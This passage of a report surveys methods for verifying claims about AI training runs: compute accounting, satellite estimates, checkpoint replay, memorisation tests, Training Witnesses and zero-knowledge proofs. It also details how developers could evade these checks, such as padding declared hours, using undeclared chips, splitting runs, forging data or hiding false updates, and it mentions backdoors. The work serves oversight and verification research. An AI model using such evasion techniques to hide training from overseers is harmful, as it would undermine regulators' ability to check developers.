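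Cloud companies already record which chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing. Ansari considers these records usable now, but each company has them only for its own customers, and none has them for a developer's private data centre. Software can also estimate what a customer's chips are doing from their power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, it identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. But if 20 of 1,000 jobs were training runs and the software was right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job, it would correctly flag 19 training runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who try to disguise their work.

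Electricity use is harder to interpret because large training runs and climate simulations both draw high power for weeks. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would lead an inspector to mistake other work for training.

Analysts can use satellite images to estimate how much power a data centre is built to use. AI chips produce so much heat that most large data centres have rows of cooling units outside or on the roof. The research group Epoch AI counts these units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and works out the power available for computers. It then infers the number of chips, often guessing their type from what the owner was buying at the time.

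Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives unusually clear error ranges. Product specifications suggest that a cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Epoch's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of the other figures it had for comparison, though it had adjusted the model using those same figures. It expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources put the power of each building at 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

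The method can also produce large errors. Epoch at first wrongly put a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts because it mistook one kind of cooling unit for another. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

Even a perfect estimate of a site's computing power would show only what the site could do. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has computing power equal to 199,000 H100s. At the 8-bit peak speed and 35 percent utilisation, the site could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 hours. If the estimate were wrong by a factor of 1.4, the time would be between 14 and 28 hours. The site could still complete hundreds of such runs in a year, but it would complete none if Google used it only to answer customers' questions. Epoch marks its identification of Google DeepMind as the site's user as "speculative".

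Satellite images are more useful for testing claims about when and where a model was trained. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of data centres in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and Memphis, Tennessee, and found inconsistencies. Images showing that a building had no roof until June would refute a developer's claim to have trained a model there in March.

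Small sites are easy to miss. The 2,048 chips DeepSeek declared would fit in 256 servers, which need about 3 megawatts, while the Federation's study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. It calculates this share from chip sales, which indicate how many chips exist even when nobody knows where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips.

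### Compute accounting

Once a verifier knows how many chips a developer has, it can test an exclusion claim such as "we trained no other large model this year". In compute accounting, the method Shavit relies on, the developer lists everything its chips did, and the verifier checks whether the listed jobs use up the available chip-hours.

Imagine a developer with 20,000 H100s over 90 days. The chips have 43.2 million hours available, and the developer declares the following:

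| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 18.0 million |
| Answering customers | 15.0 million |
| Experiments and small runs | 6.0 million |
| Repairs and idle time | 3.0 million |
| **Declared total** | **42.0 million** |
| **Unexplained** | **1.2 million** |

The chips could have performed at most 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the 1.2 million unexplained hours, even running at their 8-bit peak speed without a pause. If the rest of the list is true, the verifier can therefore rule out a second run of 10²⁵ FLOP without knowing what the developer did in those hours.

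Compute accounting can't rule out smaller training jobs. Training a model with 37 billion active weights on 200,000 pirated novels, or 25 billion tokens, takes about 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 40 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak, that is 3,900 chip-hours, and the unexplained time would be enough to do it 300 times. The method is therefore almost no help in checking whether a particular book was in the data.

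A developer could also pad the declared jobs. Suppose the main run performed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and needed 14 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation. The developer could declare 18 million chip-hours and report a utilisation of 31 percent, close to DeepSeek's 33 percent, which would free 4 million hours. If it also overstated the time spent answering customers by 2 million hours, it would have room for a secret run of just over 10²⁵ FLOP, and the declared hours would still add up to the expected total.

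*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes two checks that would make padding harder. The verifier would rerun parts of the declared jobs to see whether they produce the declared results. It would also use power meters and other sensors in the data centre to estimate the chips' total computing, and compare that with the sum of the jobs. To detect padding, the verifier needs to know how efficiently a job could have run, which the paper lists as an unsolved research problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) proposes having a secure processor beside each chip certify a model's total compute, which would reduce the need for such estimates.

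Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler way to deal with the hours chips spend serving customers. Chips training a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering a question sends out only a little text. If groups of, say, 128 chips had fast connections within the group but very slow ones to the outside, they could serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. The verifier could then check the cables instead of every job. However, a developer could still fine-tune a model within one group.

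### Undeclared chips, split runs and distillation

Compute accounting fails if the list of chips is incomplete. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 7 million H100 hours. The imaginary developer could fit it into the same 90 days with 3,250 undeclared chips, about a sixth as many as it declared. Over a year, it would need only 800. Shavit notes that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and that governments may be unable to locate many of them.

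A developer can also split a run among several sites or cloud companies, so that each sees only a modest job. The EU guidelines still require the developer to add the parts together, but a verifier looking at one company's bills would have no reason to suspect a larger run. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, and that inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres. Splitting a run slows it down, because connections between sites are slower than those inside one building and the chips spend more time waiting.

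Distillation weakens the connection between a model's compute and its abilities. A small model can learn from the answers of one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and the guidelines let the small model's developer leave the larger model's training out of the total. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. The developer is supposed to include the compute used to generate the answers, but this is difficult to check when they come from another company's model. The developer may not know how many active weights that model has, and the work happens on the other company's chips, where it looks like ordinary customer use. The developer's own chip-hours could be fully accounted for without revealing the distillation, so a verifier would have to look for it in the developer's payments to other AI companies.

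## Replaying samples of the training record

Compute accounting can't settle which texts went into a run, but a verifier with access to the training record can test this by repeating part of the training. The verifier loads a checkpoint, trains on the data the developer says came next, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. If the developer trained on something else, the two checkpoints should differ.

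### Proof of learning

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed this method in 2021 and called it proof of learning. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, since someone who stole the final weights would have no checkpoints leading up to them. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, suggest using the method to check training data. It has four steps:

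1. The developer hands over encrypted checkpoints, a list of the data it used between each one and the next, and whatever else a verifier needs to resume training.
2. The verifier tests whether the starting weights look random. Otherwise the developer could have started from a model that it had already trained on undeclared data.
3. The verifier picks some stretches between checkpoints and repeats the training for each.
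4. If any result is too far from the developer's next checkpoint, the verifier rejects the record.

Jia's group suggested replaying the stretches of training in which the weights changed most. In 2023, Chan and colleagues knew of no method for choosing stretches that had a formal guarantee of security. The verifier also has to decrypt the weights to use them, which increases the risk of theft.

Even a perfect replay covers only the weights that the developer submitted. The developer could train them further on other data and release the result. Chan and colleagues propose that the cloud company running the model be given a hash of the verified weights and refuse to run any others. This wouldn't work for a developer that runs the model in its own data centres, but the verifier could instead give the released model unusual inputs and compare its token probabilities with those of the verified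 weights.

### Why honest replays differ

Computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the answer back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 has no effect either. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the software may pick a different order each time, depending on which method is fastest at that moment.

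Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much the weights of four small models differed when training updates were repeated. For single updates of an image model, the difference was about 10⁻⁸ on the same chip and about 10⁻⁷ on a different chip. Low-precision number formats, which speed up training, made some differences up to 1,000 times larger. Fixing the order of calculations removed the difference on the same chip, but weights computed on two different chips then differed by about 10⁻⁶.

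A verifier's tolerance, the margin of error it accepts, may therefore suit one chip but not another. If a verifier measured errors of 10⁻⁸ on its own chip and made that the limit, it could reject an honest developer whose chip produced errors 100 times larger.

Choi and colleagues use a relative error for longer stretches. They divide the distance between the replayed and reported checkpoints by the average of their distances from the previous checkpoint. If each is 10 units from the previous checkpoint and they are 0.5 units apart, the error is 0.05.

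### Proof of training data

Proof of learning only has to resist forgeries that take less computation than the original training, because a thief who used more could have trained a model honestly. A developer that wants to hide its training data might be willing to use more. Choi and colleagues therefore defined a stricter problem, proof of training data. A valid procedure must, with high probability, accept an honest record and reject any record that names a different dataset, however much computation the developer could feasibly put into the forgery.

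To meet this definition, a procedure has to establish that the checkpoints came from training on the declared data and prevent the developer from finding a second dataset that would lead to the same final weights. Choi and colleagues offer tests for both requirements but no proof that the tests always work. Rerunning all of the training would be more reliable, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

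One defence against a second dataset is to stop the developer from choosing the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes together, appends a number of its choice and hashes the result. The final hash seeds a public random-number generator, which produces the starting weights and shuffles the data. The developer can change the number to do several runs on the same data, but it can't control which starting weights or data order each number produces.

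Changing one character in one document would change both the starting weights and the order. The developer can't design documents to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it must fix the dataset before it knows what the weights will be. A verifier can recompute the seed from the hashes alone. Choi and colleagues argue that finding a seed whose starting weights lead to a chosen final model would take an impractical number of attempts, but their argument depends on an assumption about neural networks that they don't prove.

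### What a model remembers after each stretch

To avoid retraining every stretch, Choi and colleagues rely on language models being temporarily better at predicting text they have just trained on. They measure this memorisation as the model's average prediction error on texts the developer held out of training, minus its error on the text in question.

Suppose a checkpoint has an average error of 3.20 on held-out texts and 3.21 on one document. Its memorisation of the document is the first error minus the second, or −0.01. The training record lists the document in the next stretch of training. After that stretch, the errors are 3.18 and 3.10, so memorisation is 0.08. The increase of 0.09 suggests that the document was in that stretch. Memorisation then fades as training continues.

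One document is weak evidence, but a verifier can combine results from many. If the declared order were false, about half the documents in a sample should show a jump above the median for the whole dataset. The probability that at least 70 out of 100 would do so by chance is about 1 in 25,000.

A verifier can use the same measure to detect that a developer skipped some of its declared data. Suppose the verifier marks the level below which 10 percent of held-out texts fall, and only 1 percent of texts fall below it in a stretch that the developer trained on in full. If the developer had skipped half the stretch, about 5.5 percent would fall below it. Dividing the share of texts below the mark by 10 percent gives an upper limit on the share that the developer skipped. The limit is 55 percent for the half-skipped stretch and 10 percent for the full one.

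### Tests on false records

Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, which divided the run into 18 stretches. They then made four kinds of false training record.

| False record | Memorisation test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two different runs joined together | No memory of data from before the join | Unusually large change in the weights |
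| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | No jump for the declared data | Error on held-out text looked normal |
| Undeclared data added to one stretch | Found nothing | Larger change in the weights; replay gave a different result |
| Declared data left out | Distinguished even a 5 percent omission from an honest stretch | Replay can confirm it |

The memorisation test missed the added data because it covers only texts the developer declared. Replay detected it, both when the researchers added 50 percent more web text to a stretch of training and when they added 5 percent program code.

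Memorisation also appeared in three models from the Pythia family, whose developers published the exact order of the training data. It was clearer in larger models. In the smallest, with 70 million weights, it weakened towards the end of training, and the test for omitted data gave no useful limit. The largest had only 1 billion weights, so the trend is encouraging for today's much bigger models but doesn't show how well the test works on them.

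The new tests require about 1.3 percent as much computation as the training. For each stretch, the verifier measures prediction errors on four samples, each equal in size to 1 percent of the stretch's data, and measuring the errors takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text. Replaying one stretch of an 18-stretch run adds another 5.6 percent.

### How many stretches to replay

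If a fraction *f* of the stretches is false and the verifier replays *n* at random, the probability of replaying at least one false stretch is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of stretches that are false | Chance of finding one in 60 replays | Replays for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that the run has many more stretches than the verifier replays. It also assumes that the verifier picks the stretches at random after the developer has committed to the record, for example by publishing its hash. A developer who knew the choice in advance could record only those stretches honestly.

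With a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, the main stage of the larger Olmo 3 model would have about 650 stretches. Replaying 60 of them would take 72,000 chip-hours, compared with 780,000 for the run, and would cost $144,000 at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed. A regulator checking a few important models could afford this, but might miss the 200,000 pirated novels imagined earlier. Their 25 billion tokens would fill only about three stretches, and 60 random replays would have a 25 percent chance of including at least one of those.

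If the developer instead mixed the novels evenly through the run, every replayed stretch would include some of them. But they would make up less than half a percent of each stretch, and the verifier would have to distinguish their effect from hardware noise. The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested was about 3 percent of a stretch. They conclude that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, hidden behaviours that a few training examples can teach a model.

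Saving checkpoints more often would reduce the computation needed for each replay, but storage soon becomes a problem. To resume training, the verifier needs the weights and two running averages that the software keeps for each weight. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint for a model with 32 billion weights takes up 384 gigabytes. Saving one after each of 650,000 updates would take about 250 petabytes.

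The 2023 method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, because the seed requires data that exists before the run. A verifier could still replay updates from the model's stored answers, but would have to check separately that the model wrote those answers at that point in the run.

### Whether forged data can pass a replay

A tolerance could allow data forging, in which the developer replaces some of the data in its record with different data that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. Earlier papers argued that verifiers couldn't distinguish the resulting small differences in the weights from hardware noise. If so, a developer could train on a private medical record and then produce apparently valid evidence that it hadn't.

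Suliman and colleagues compared known forgeries with the noise they had measured, and most were easy to detect. When a forgery replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest noise in two number formats and 100 times in a third. Replacing a single example in a large batch sometimes brought the error close to the noise, but the results varied widely during training. Developers often train on the same example several times, and a forger would have to avoid detection each time.

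The researchers also studied whether a forgery could match the original exactly. They proved that for some simple networks, infinitely many batches have the same effect on the weights. But nearly all of these batches contain impossible data, such as pixels with values that no image file can hold, and nobody knows an efficient way to find valid ones.

These results are reassuring for a verifier that has measured its noise carefully. But they come from models with fewer than 6 million weights, so a verifier of a large language model would need to repeat the measurements on its own hardware. Some researchers would allow no error, reasoning that the original chips, software and random seeds should reproduce a run exactly. Suliman and colleagues consider that generally unrealistic, because a verifier often won't have the original chips.

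### Replays that match exactly

Two systems from late 2026 make training exactly repeatable, so a verifier needs no tolerance and can treat any difference as a failure, even one caused by a single undeclared document.

The more ambitious one comes from the company Gensyn. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights whose training steps anyone can repeat exactly on an Nvidia chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. Gensyn's software adds numbers in the same order and follows the same rounding rules on every device. It calculates each random number from a seed and a position, so the number doesn't depend on how many chips share the work. The order of the data doesn't depend on the number of chips either. The company published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step.

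Gensyn trained the model on 48 H100 chips for about a month, at roughly five times the cost of ordinary training. Much of the extra cost came from giving up the fastest calculation methods on each chip. The company used 8-bit numbers to limit the slowdown, and after 400 billion tokens the model's prediction error was about 0.2 higher than that of a normally trained version. Few companies competing to build the best model would voluntarily accept the extra expense and the higher error.

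An exact match on one step doesn't verify the others. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each, so that together they cover the whole run. Based on the reported speed, the run had about 86,000 steps, and one H100 would need around 15 minutes for each. Checking every step once would take more than 20,000 chip-hours, about two thirds of what the training took. Several people would have to check each step, since a volunteer could approve one without running it. If every step matched, that would be unusually strong evidence for an exclusion claim, because there would be no unexplained change in the weights that undeclared data could have caused.

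The other system is for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model and want to know whether the company did the work. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, require the verifier to use the same type of chip and the same software as the company. With that restriction, they repeated 2,100 training steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Making training exactly repeatable and keeping the records slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model by 13 to 50 percent, depending on the length of the texts, which is a far smaller slowdown than with Gensyn's system.

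Xia and colleagues also mention Hawkeye, a 2026 method that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. If it could be extended to all the calculations in training, a developer could keep its fast methods and the verifier would imitate them, but the verifier's replays would be much slower.

### Choosing suspicious steps

A verifier can concentrate on steps that look unusual instead of choosing entirely at random. In ReplayAudit, the company reports the prediction error and the size of the weight change at every step, and commits to these reports before the verifier draws its sample. The verifier then makes about 80 percent of its checks on the 15 percent of steps with the most unusual figures, and spreads the rest more widely.

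In one test, Xia and colleagues planted three false entries in the record of a 100-step run. The verifier sampled ten steps, accepted the first seven it checked, and rejected the eighth, for which the company had reported no change in the weights. The check took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. It took that long because the verifier often had to replay several earlier steps to reach a sampled one.

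The ranking helps with some kinds of cheating but not others. When five steps in 100 used the wrong learning rate, which controls how far the weights move, the verifier needed 12 checks with the ranking instead of 37 without it to have a 90 percent chance of selecting at least one of them. This cut the checking time by 49 percent. When the company had skipped five updates, none of them stood out, and the verifier needed 46 checks, which took 38 percent longer than checking without the ranking.

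The researchers knew which steps were false when they calculated these numbers, but a real verifier would not. A dishonest company could also make its false steps look ordinary, because it writes the reports that determine the ranking. Random checks are therefore still necessary, and Choi and colleagues likewise include randomly chosen stretches alongside the suspicious ones.

### Training Witnesses

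In the methods described so far, the verifier needs AI chips, the training data and full checkpoints. Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, runs the replays on the developer's own machines during training. The verifier later checks a compact record, without having to see how the developer trained the model.

After every update, the system records hashes of the data and sketches of the weights before and after. To make each sketch, it multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random numbers, which condenses them into a much smaller set, and hashes the result. A change that left the sketch intact would have to affect many weights, so checking a single weight at random would be more likely to find it.

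Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, and the system signs every entry with a new key, so the developer can't edit an entry later without breaking the chain of hashes and signatures. Once an entry is complete, the system uses its hash to decide whether to replay the update, so the developer can't know in advance which updates will be checked and cheat only on the others. The system also limits the size of the training program, because a developer could otherwise hide text in it instead of declaring that text as data.

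The chain can help check both inclusion and exclusion claims. It contains a short hash for every sequence of tokens of a certain length. A publisher could hash a passage from one of its articles and look for a match without seeing the rest of the data. If the chain is valid and there is no match, the developer didn't declare that passage, and the replays limit how much undeclared data the developer could have used. However, an edited or translated copy would have different hashes. The chain also doesn't cover the data used to produce the starting weights, so for a fine-tuned model it covers only the fine-tuning.

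Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On the largest, which they trained on two chips, it increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. Replaying 1 percent of updates almost always revealed additions, omissions and substitutions large enough, according to earlier research, to plant a backdoor. The researchers also tried to alter a finished model without changing its sketch, but every change that meaningfully affected the model's answers was detectable.

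The tests on training data spread the false data evenly over the run. A developer that concentrated it in a few updates would be much harder to catch. At a replay rate of 1 percent, a developer would have to falsify 299 updates before the system had a 95 percent chance of replaying at least one. The 10,000 test questions imagined earlier, at 2 million tokens, would fit into a single Olmo batch, which would have a 99 percent chance of escaping replay. One exposure might not raise the model's scores much, but if the developer repeated the questions in ten updates, there would still be a 90 percent chance that none of them is replayed.

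The scheme also depends on the program that signs the entries and picks the updates to replay. It runs on the developer's computer, where the developer controls almost everything else. Liu and Sharma scrambled the program's code to hide its keys, and they assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate it. They tested this by having an AI coding agent try to produce a false chain that would pass as valid, and it failed after eight hours. They acknowledge that they did not do a full professional security audit. A company with a billion-dollar model at stake could have a team of specialists work on an attack for months. For their formal proofs, Liu and Sharma assume a slower version that uses a zero-knowledge proof to verify the program.

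## Cryptographic proofs of training

Replay tests only selected training steps, and a verifier needs the developer's data and checkpoints to replay them. A zero-knowledge proof of training could remove both limits. It convinces a verifier that specific weights result from running a specific algorithm on a specific dataset, without revealing anything else. The developer publishes hash commitments to the data and weights but keeps both secret. A complete proof covers every step, so a developer that trained on even one undeclared document would have to break the cryptography to produce a valid proof.

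Cryptographic proofs of training usually reveal the training method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the method, often a trade secret, is essentially part of the public proof or of the program that checks it.

### Committing to the data

A Merkle tree lets a developer show that its dataset contains one document without revealing the whole dataset, which it would have to do if it had hashed the dataset as one file. The developer hashes each record separately, then hashes the results together in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. With four records, A, B, C and D, it hashes the results for A and B together to get AB, and those for C and D to get CD. It then hashes AB and CD together to get the root, which it publishes.

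Suppose C is a newspaper's article. To show the newspaper that C is in the dataset, the developer sends it the hash of D and the value AB. The newspaper hashes its own copy of C, combines the result with the hash of D to get CD, and combines CD with AB. If the final value equals the published root, the dataset contains C. The newspaper can check this without seeing any of the other records.

The number of hashes grows slowly with the dataset. For the 9.7 billion web documents that the Olmo team kept, the developer would send 34 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

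### Proving that a text is absent

The developer can't easily use this tree to prove that a fifth record, E, is not in it. That requires a tree whose records are sorted, for example by hash. Suppose the four hashes, shortened to two digits, are 17, 42, 68 and 91, and the hash of E is 55. The developer shows that 42 is in second place and 68 is in third. If the tree is sorted correctly, E can't be in it, because 55 would have to come between them.

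The verifier also needs a proof that the whole tree is in order, since a dishonest developer could have put 55 in fourth place. It needs another proof that the ordered tree holds the same records the training run used. But the random strings that protect secret records from guessing leave E with no fixed place in the order. One solution is for the developer to compute every record's place with a single secret key and prove that it used the same key for E.

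Like the hash search in Liu and Sharma's system, this proof rules out only an exact copy. If the developer used a paraphrase of E, or the same photograph saved in another format, the hash would be different and the proof that 55 is absent would still be valid. A developer could also store a novel with every letter shifted by one place and have the training program shift them back, though a verifier who read the program might notice.

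*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposed a check that doesn't depend on exact copies. The developer commits to a limit on the share of its data that a public classifier would flag, then proves what the classifier finds in randomly chosen records. If the classifier flagged none of 10,000 records, the verifier could be 99 percent confident that it would flag less than 0.05 percent of the dataset. That could rule out pirated novels making up 0.25 percent of the records, provided the classifier recognises them, but not a test set of 10,000 questions among billions of documents.

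### From a training step to equations

Proof systems work on equations, so the developer has to translate each training step into them. Imagine a model with one weight, which makes a prediction by multiplying its input by that weight. The weight is 3, the input is 2 and the correct answer is 7, so the prediction of 6 is too low. With a learning rate of 0.1, the training step raises the weight to 3.2. Four equations describe the step:

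- prediction = weight × input
- error = prediction − answer
- gradient = error × input
- 10 × new weight = 10 × old weight − gradient

The error is −1, the gradient is −2, and both sides of the last equation equal 32. If the input and answer match the committed dataset, and the two weights match the committed checkpoints, the new checkpoint is what honest training would have produced.

Real systems first scale the weights and round them to whole numbers. Some functions in a neural network don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications. For these, the developer uses a fixed table of all permitted input-output pairs and proves that every pair it used is in the table.

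Checking billions of equations one at a time would take the verifier far too long. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the sumcheck protocol, which many systems use instead. Each round halves the number of terms in the sum being checked, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round, the developer sends a short formula and the verifier replies with a random number. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and the curves these formulas describe can cross only a few times, so a false formula almost never agrees with the true one at a random point. The fine-tuning system in *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses random numbers drawn from about 2²⁵⁴ possibilities. The developer can instead derive these numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, which lets anyone check the finished proof later.

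The last task is to combine the steps. A developer can prove that the second step was done correctly and that its proof of the first is valid, then do the same for the third, and so on. The final proof covers the whole run without growing longer at each step. Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) works this way. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead stacks similar calculations from many steps and proves them together. Grouping 1,024 steps cut its average proving time from 49 seconds per step to 0.86.

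### What the existing systems cost

Garg and colleagues built the first practical system for cryptographic proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024), a summary by one of the system's designers, begins with the demands of laws such as the AI Act. Kaizen extended such proofs to small image-recognition networks, as did ZkAudit, a 2024 system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects the figures for these three systems.

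| System | Weights | What one proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg et al. (2023) | 1,000 | Whole run | 10 minutes, plus 62 for commitments | 350 MB | 30 s |
| zkDL (2023) | 10 million | One step, averaged over 1,024 | 0.86 s | 9 kB with commitments | 0.19 s |
| Kaizen (2024) | 10.1 million | One step | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
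| ZkAudit (2024) | 3.5 million | One step | 328 s | 9 kB | 0.006 s |
| zkLoRA (2025) | 3 to 13 billion | One fine-tuning step on one example | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments | 136–233 MB of commitments | 1.9–3.7 s |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the networks, hardware and batch sizes differ. zkDL's network, for instance, has a simpler structure than Kaizen's. zkLoRA handles much larger models partly because it proves a kind of fine-tuning that takes less computation, leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system for similar fine-tuning that takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four chips, with proofs that take under 0.2 seconds to check.

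Liang and colleagues' own system has some of the most impressive figures of 2026, but despite its name it doesn't prove training. The developer commits to the weights, the verifier then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a text of 512 tokens and a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main calculations takes 131 seconds. The proof doesn't cover the training run, so the length of the run doesn't affect this time, and a developer could pass with a model trained entirely on undeclared data.

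### The distance to a full training run

Liu and Sharma cite zkDL's speed of "less than a second per update for 10M parameters" and say such proofs are usually too slow to be practical. The larger Olmo 3 model has 3,200 times as many weights as zkDL's network, and each batch in its main training stage contains 8 million tokens instead of 64 small images. The time needed to prove one of its updates would depend heavily on how proving time grows with model size and batch size.

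| Starting point | Scaling assumption | One update on one chip | 650,000 updates on 1,024 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL: 0.86 s | Grows with the weights only | 46 minutes | 20 days |
| zkDL: 0.86 s | Grows with weights × examples, counting a token as an image | 11 years | 6,900 years |
| zkLoRA, 13 billion weights: 327 s for 2,048 tokens | Grows with weights × tokens | 36 days | 63 years |
| Attestable, 31 billion weights: 53 tokens per second | Training costs three times as much to prove as answering | 5 days | 9 years |

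The training itself took about 32 days on 1,024 chips. The third and fourth rows start from figures in Xia and colleagues' paper. Attestable is a commercial system that proves a model's answers rather than its training. The factor of three arises because training needs 6 FLOP per weight for each token, while answering needs 2.

The estimate of 20 days is too low because zkDL's proving time can't stay the same for a batch of 8 million tokens, even though it hardly changed when the batch grew from 16 images to 64. Committing to the weights alone would take longer than 46 minutes. Liang and colleagues needed 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, which is more than an hour for a model of Olmo's size, and in full training nearly all the weights change at every update. The estimate of 6,900 years is probably too high, because the work of proving a matrix multiplication grows with the size of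 the matrices rather than the number of multiplications.

The other two estimates start from language models closer to Olmo's size and imply that proving would take roughly 100 to 700 times as much compute as training. Neither system proves full training, so these figures are still guesses. Even at the low end, a developer would need over 100,000 chips to prove the Olmo run in the time that 1,024 chips took to train the model. Llama 3.1 405B took more than 30 times as much training compute as Olmo. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

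Much of the overhead comes from a poor fit with the hardware. AI chips are fast at arithmetic with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. The developer also has to account for every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, these results take up 2.9 terabytes, and an 80-gigabyte chip can handle them only by processing one layer at a time. Xia and colleagues measured six systems and found that the most demanding operation varied with the system and the length of the text, so speeding up a single operation would not be enough.

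Rounding causes another difficulty. The existing systems prove a calculation with whole numbers, but developers normally train with floating-point numbers, which chips round differently. Over hundreds of thousands of updates, these differences would add up, and the proof would cover different weights from the ones released. So a developer would have to train with whole numbers from the start.

### Proving only a sample

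Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only a sample of the training computation, to make proofs practical. The developer trains with ordinary floating-point numbers, using software that gives the same result every time, and publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. Devices on the network cables record hashes of the data passing between machines, so the developer can't fabricate a run. The auditor later picks a step, the developer repeats it, and a proof shows that randomly chosen numbers in the result are correct.

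With 4,605 such numbers, the auditor would almost certainly catch an error that affected 1 percent of a result. If only one number in a million were wrong, the chance of catching the error would be under 0.5 percent. The auditor also has to pick a false step to check, so a few false steps among 650,000 would probably go undetected, as they would in a replay.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and that a working version would take about three years to build. The design would also keep the model's architecture secret. But they list thirteen unsolved problems, and the design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 or the reinforcement learning at the end of Olmo 3's training. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, hosted by the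 non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more cautious. It proposes examining evidence on computers cut off from all networks, with zero-knowledge proofs as a second option for when they mature.

### What a perfect proof leaves open

If proofs took little computation, a developer could prove a whole training run that began with random weights. The proof would establish the unusually strong exclusion claim that no text outside the committed dataset and the training program could have shaped the model. The developer's description of the dataset could still be false.

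A valid proof of training does not show that the training data is accurate. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather report. Cryptography can guarantee that a program took the report from a particular website, but not that the report is correct. Similarly, if a medical dataset labels healthy X-rays as showing tumours, a valid proof shows only that the developer trained on those labels. ZkAudit lets a developer prove further facts about its committed data, such as how many images belong to a given owner, but the count will be wrong if the data lists the wrong owners.

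Cryptographic signatures can help prove facts from outside the computation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies computations that rely on an outside source, such as a human judgement or an experiment. It shows, in a standard theoretical model, that zero-knowledge proofs can't cover all such computations, but can if the source signs each answer. A photo agency could sign a licence for every image it sells, and a developer could then prove that each image in its dataset has a signed licence, without revealing the images. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* has a related safeguard that makes the proof fail if the developer uses a record from outside a committed list of permitted data.

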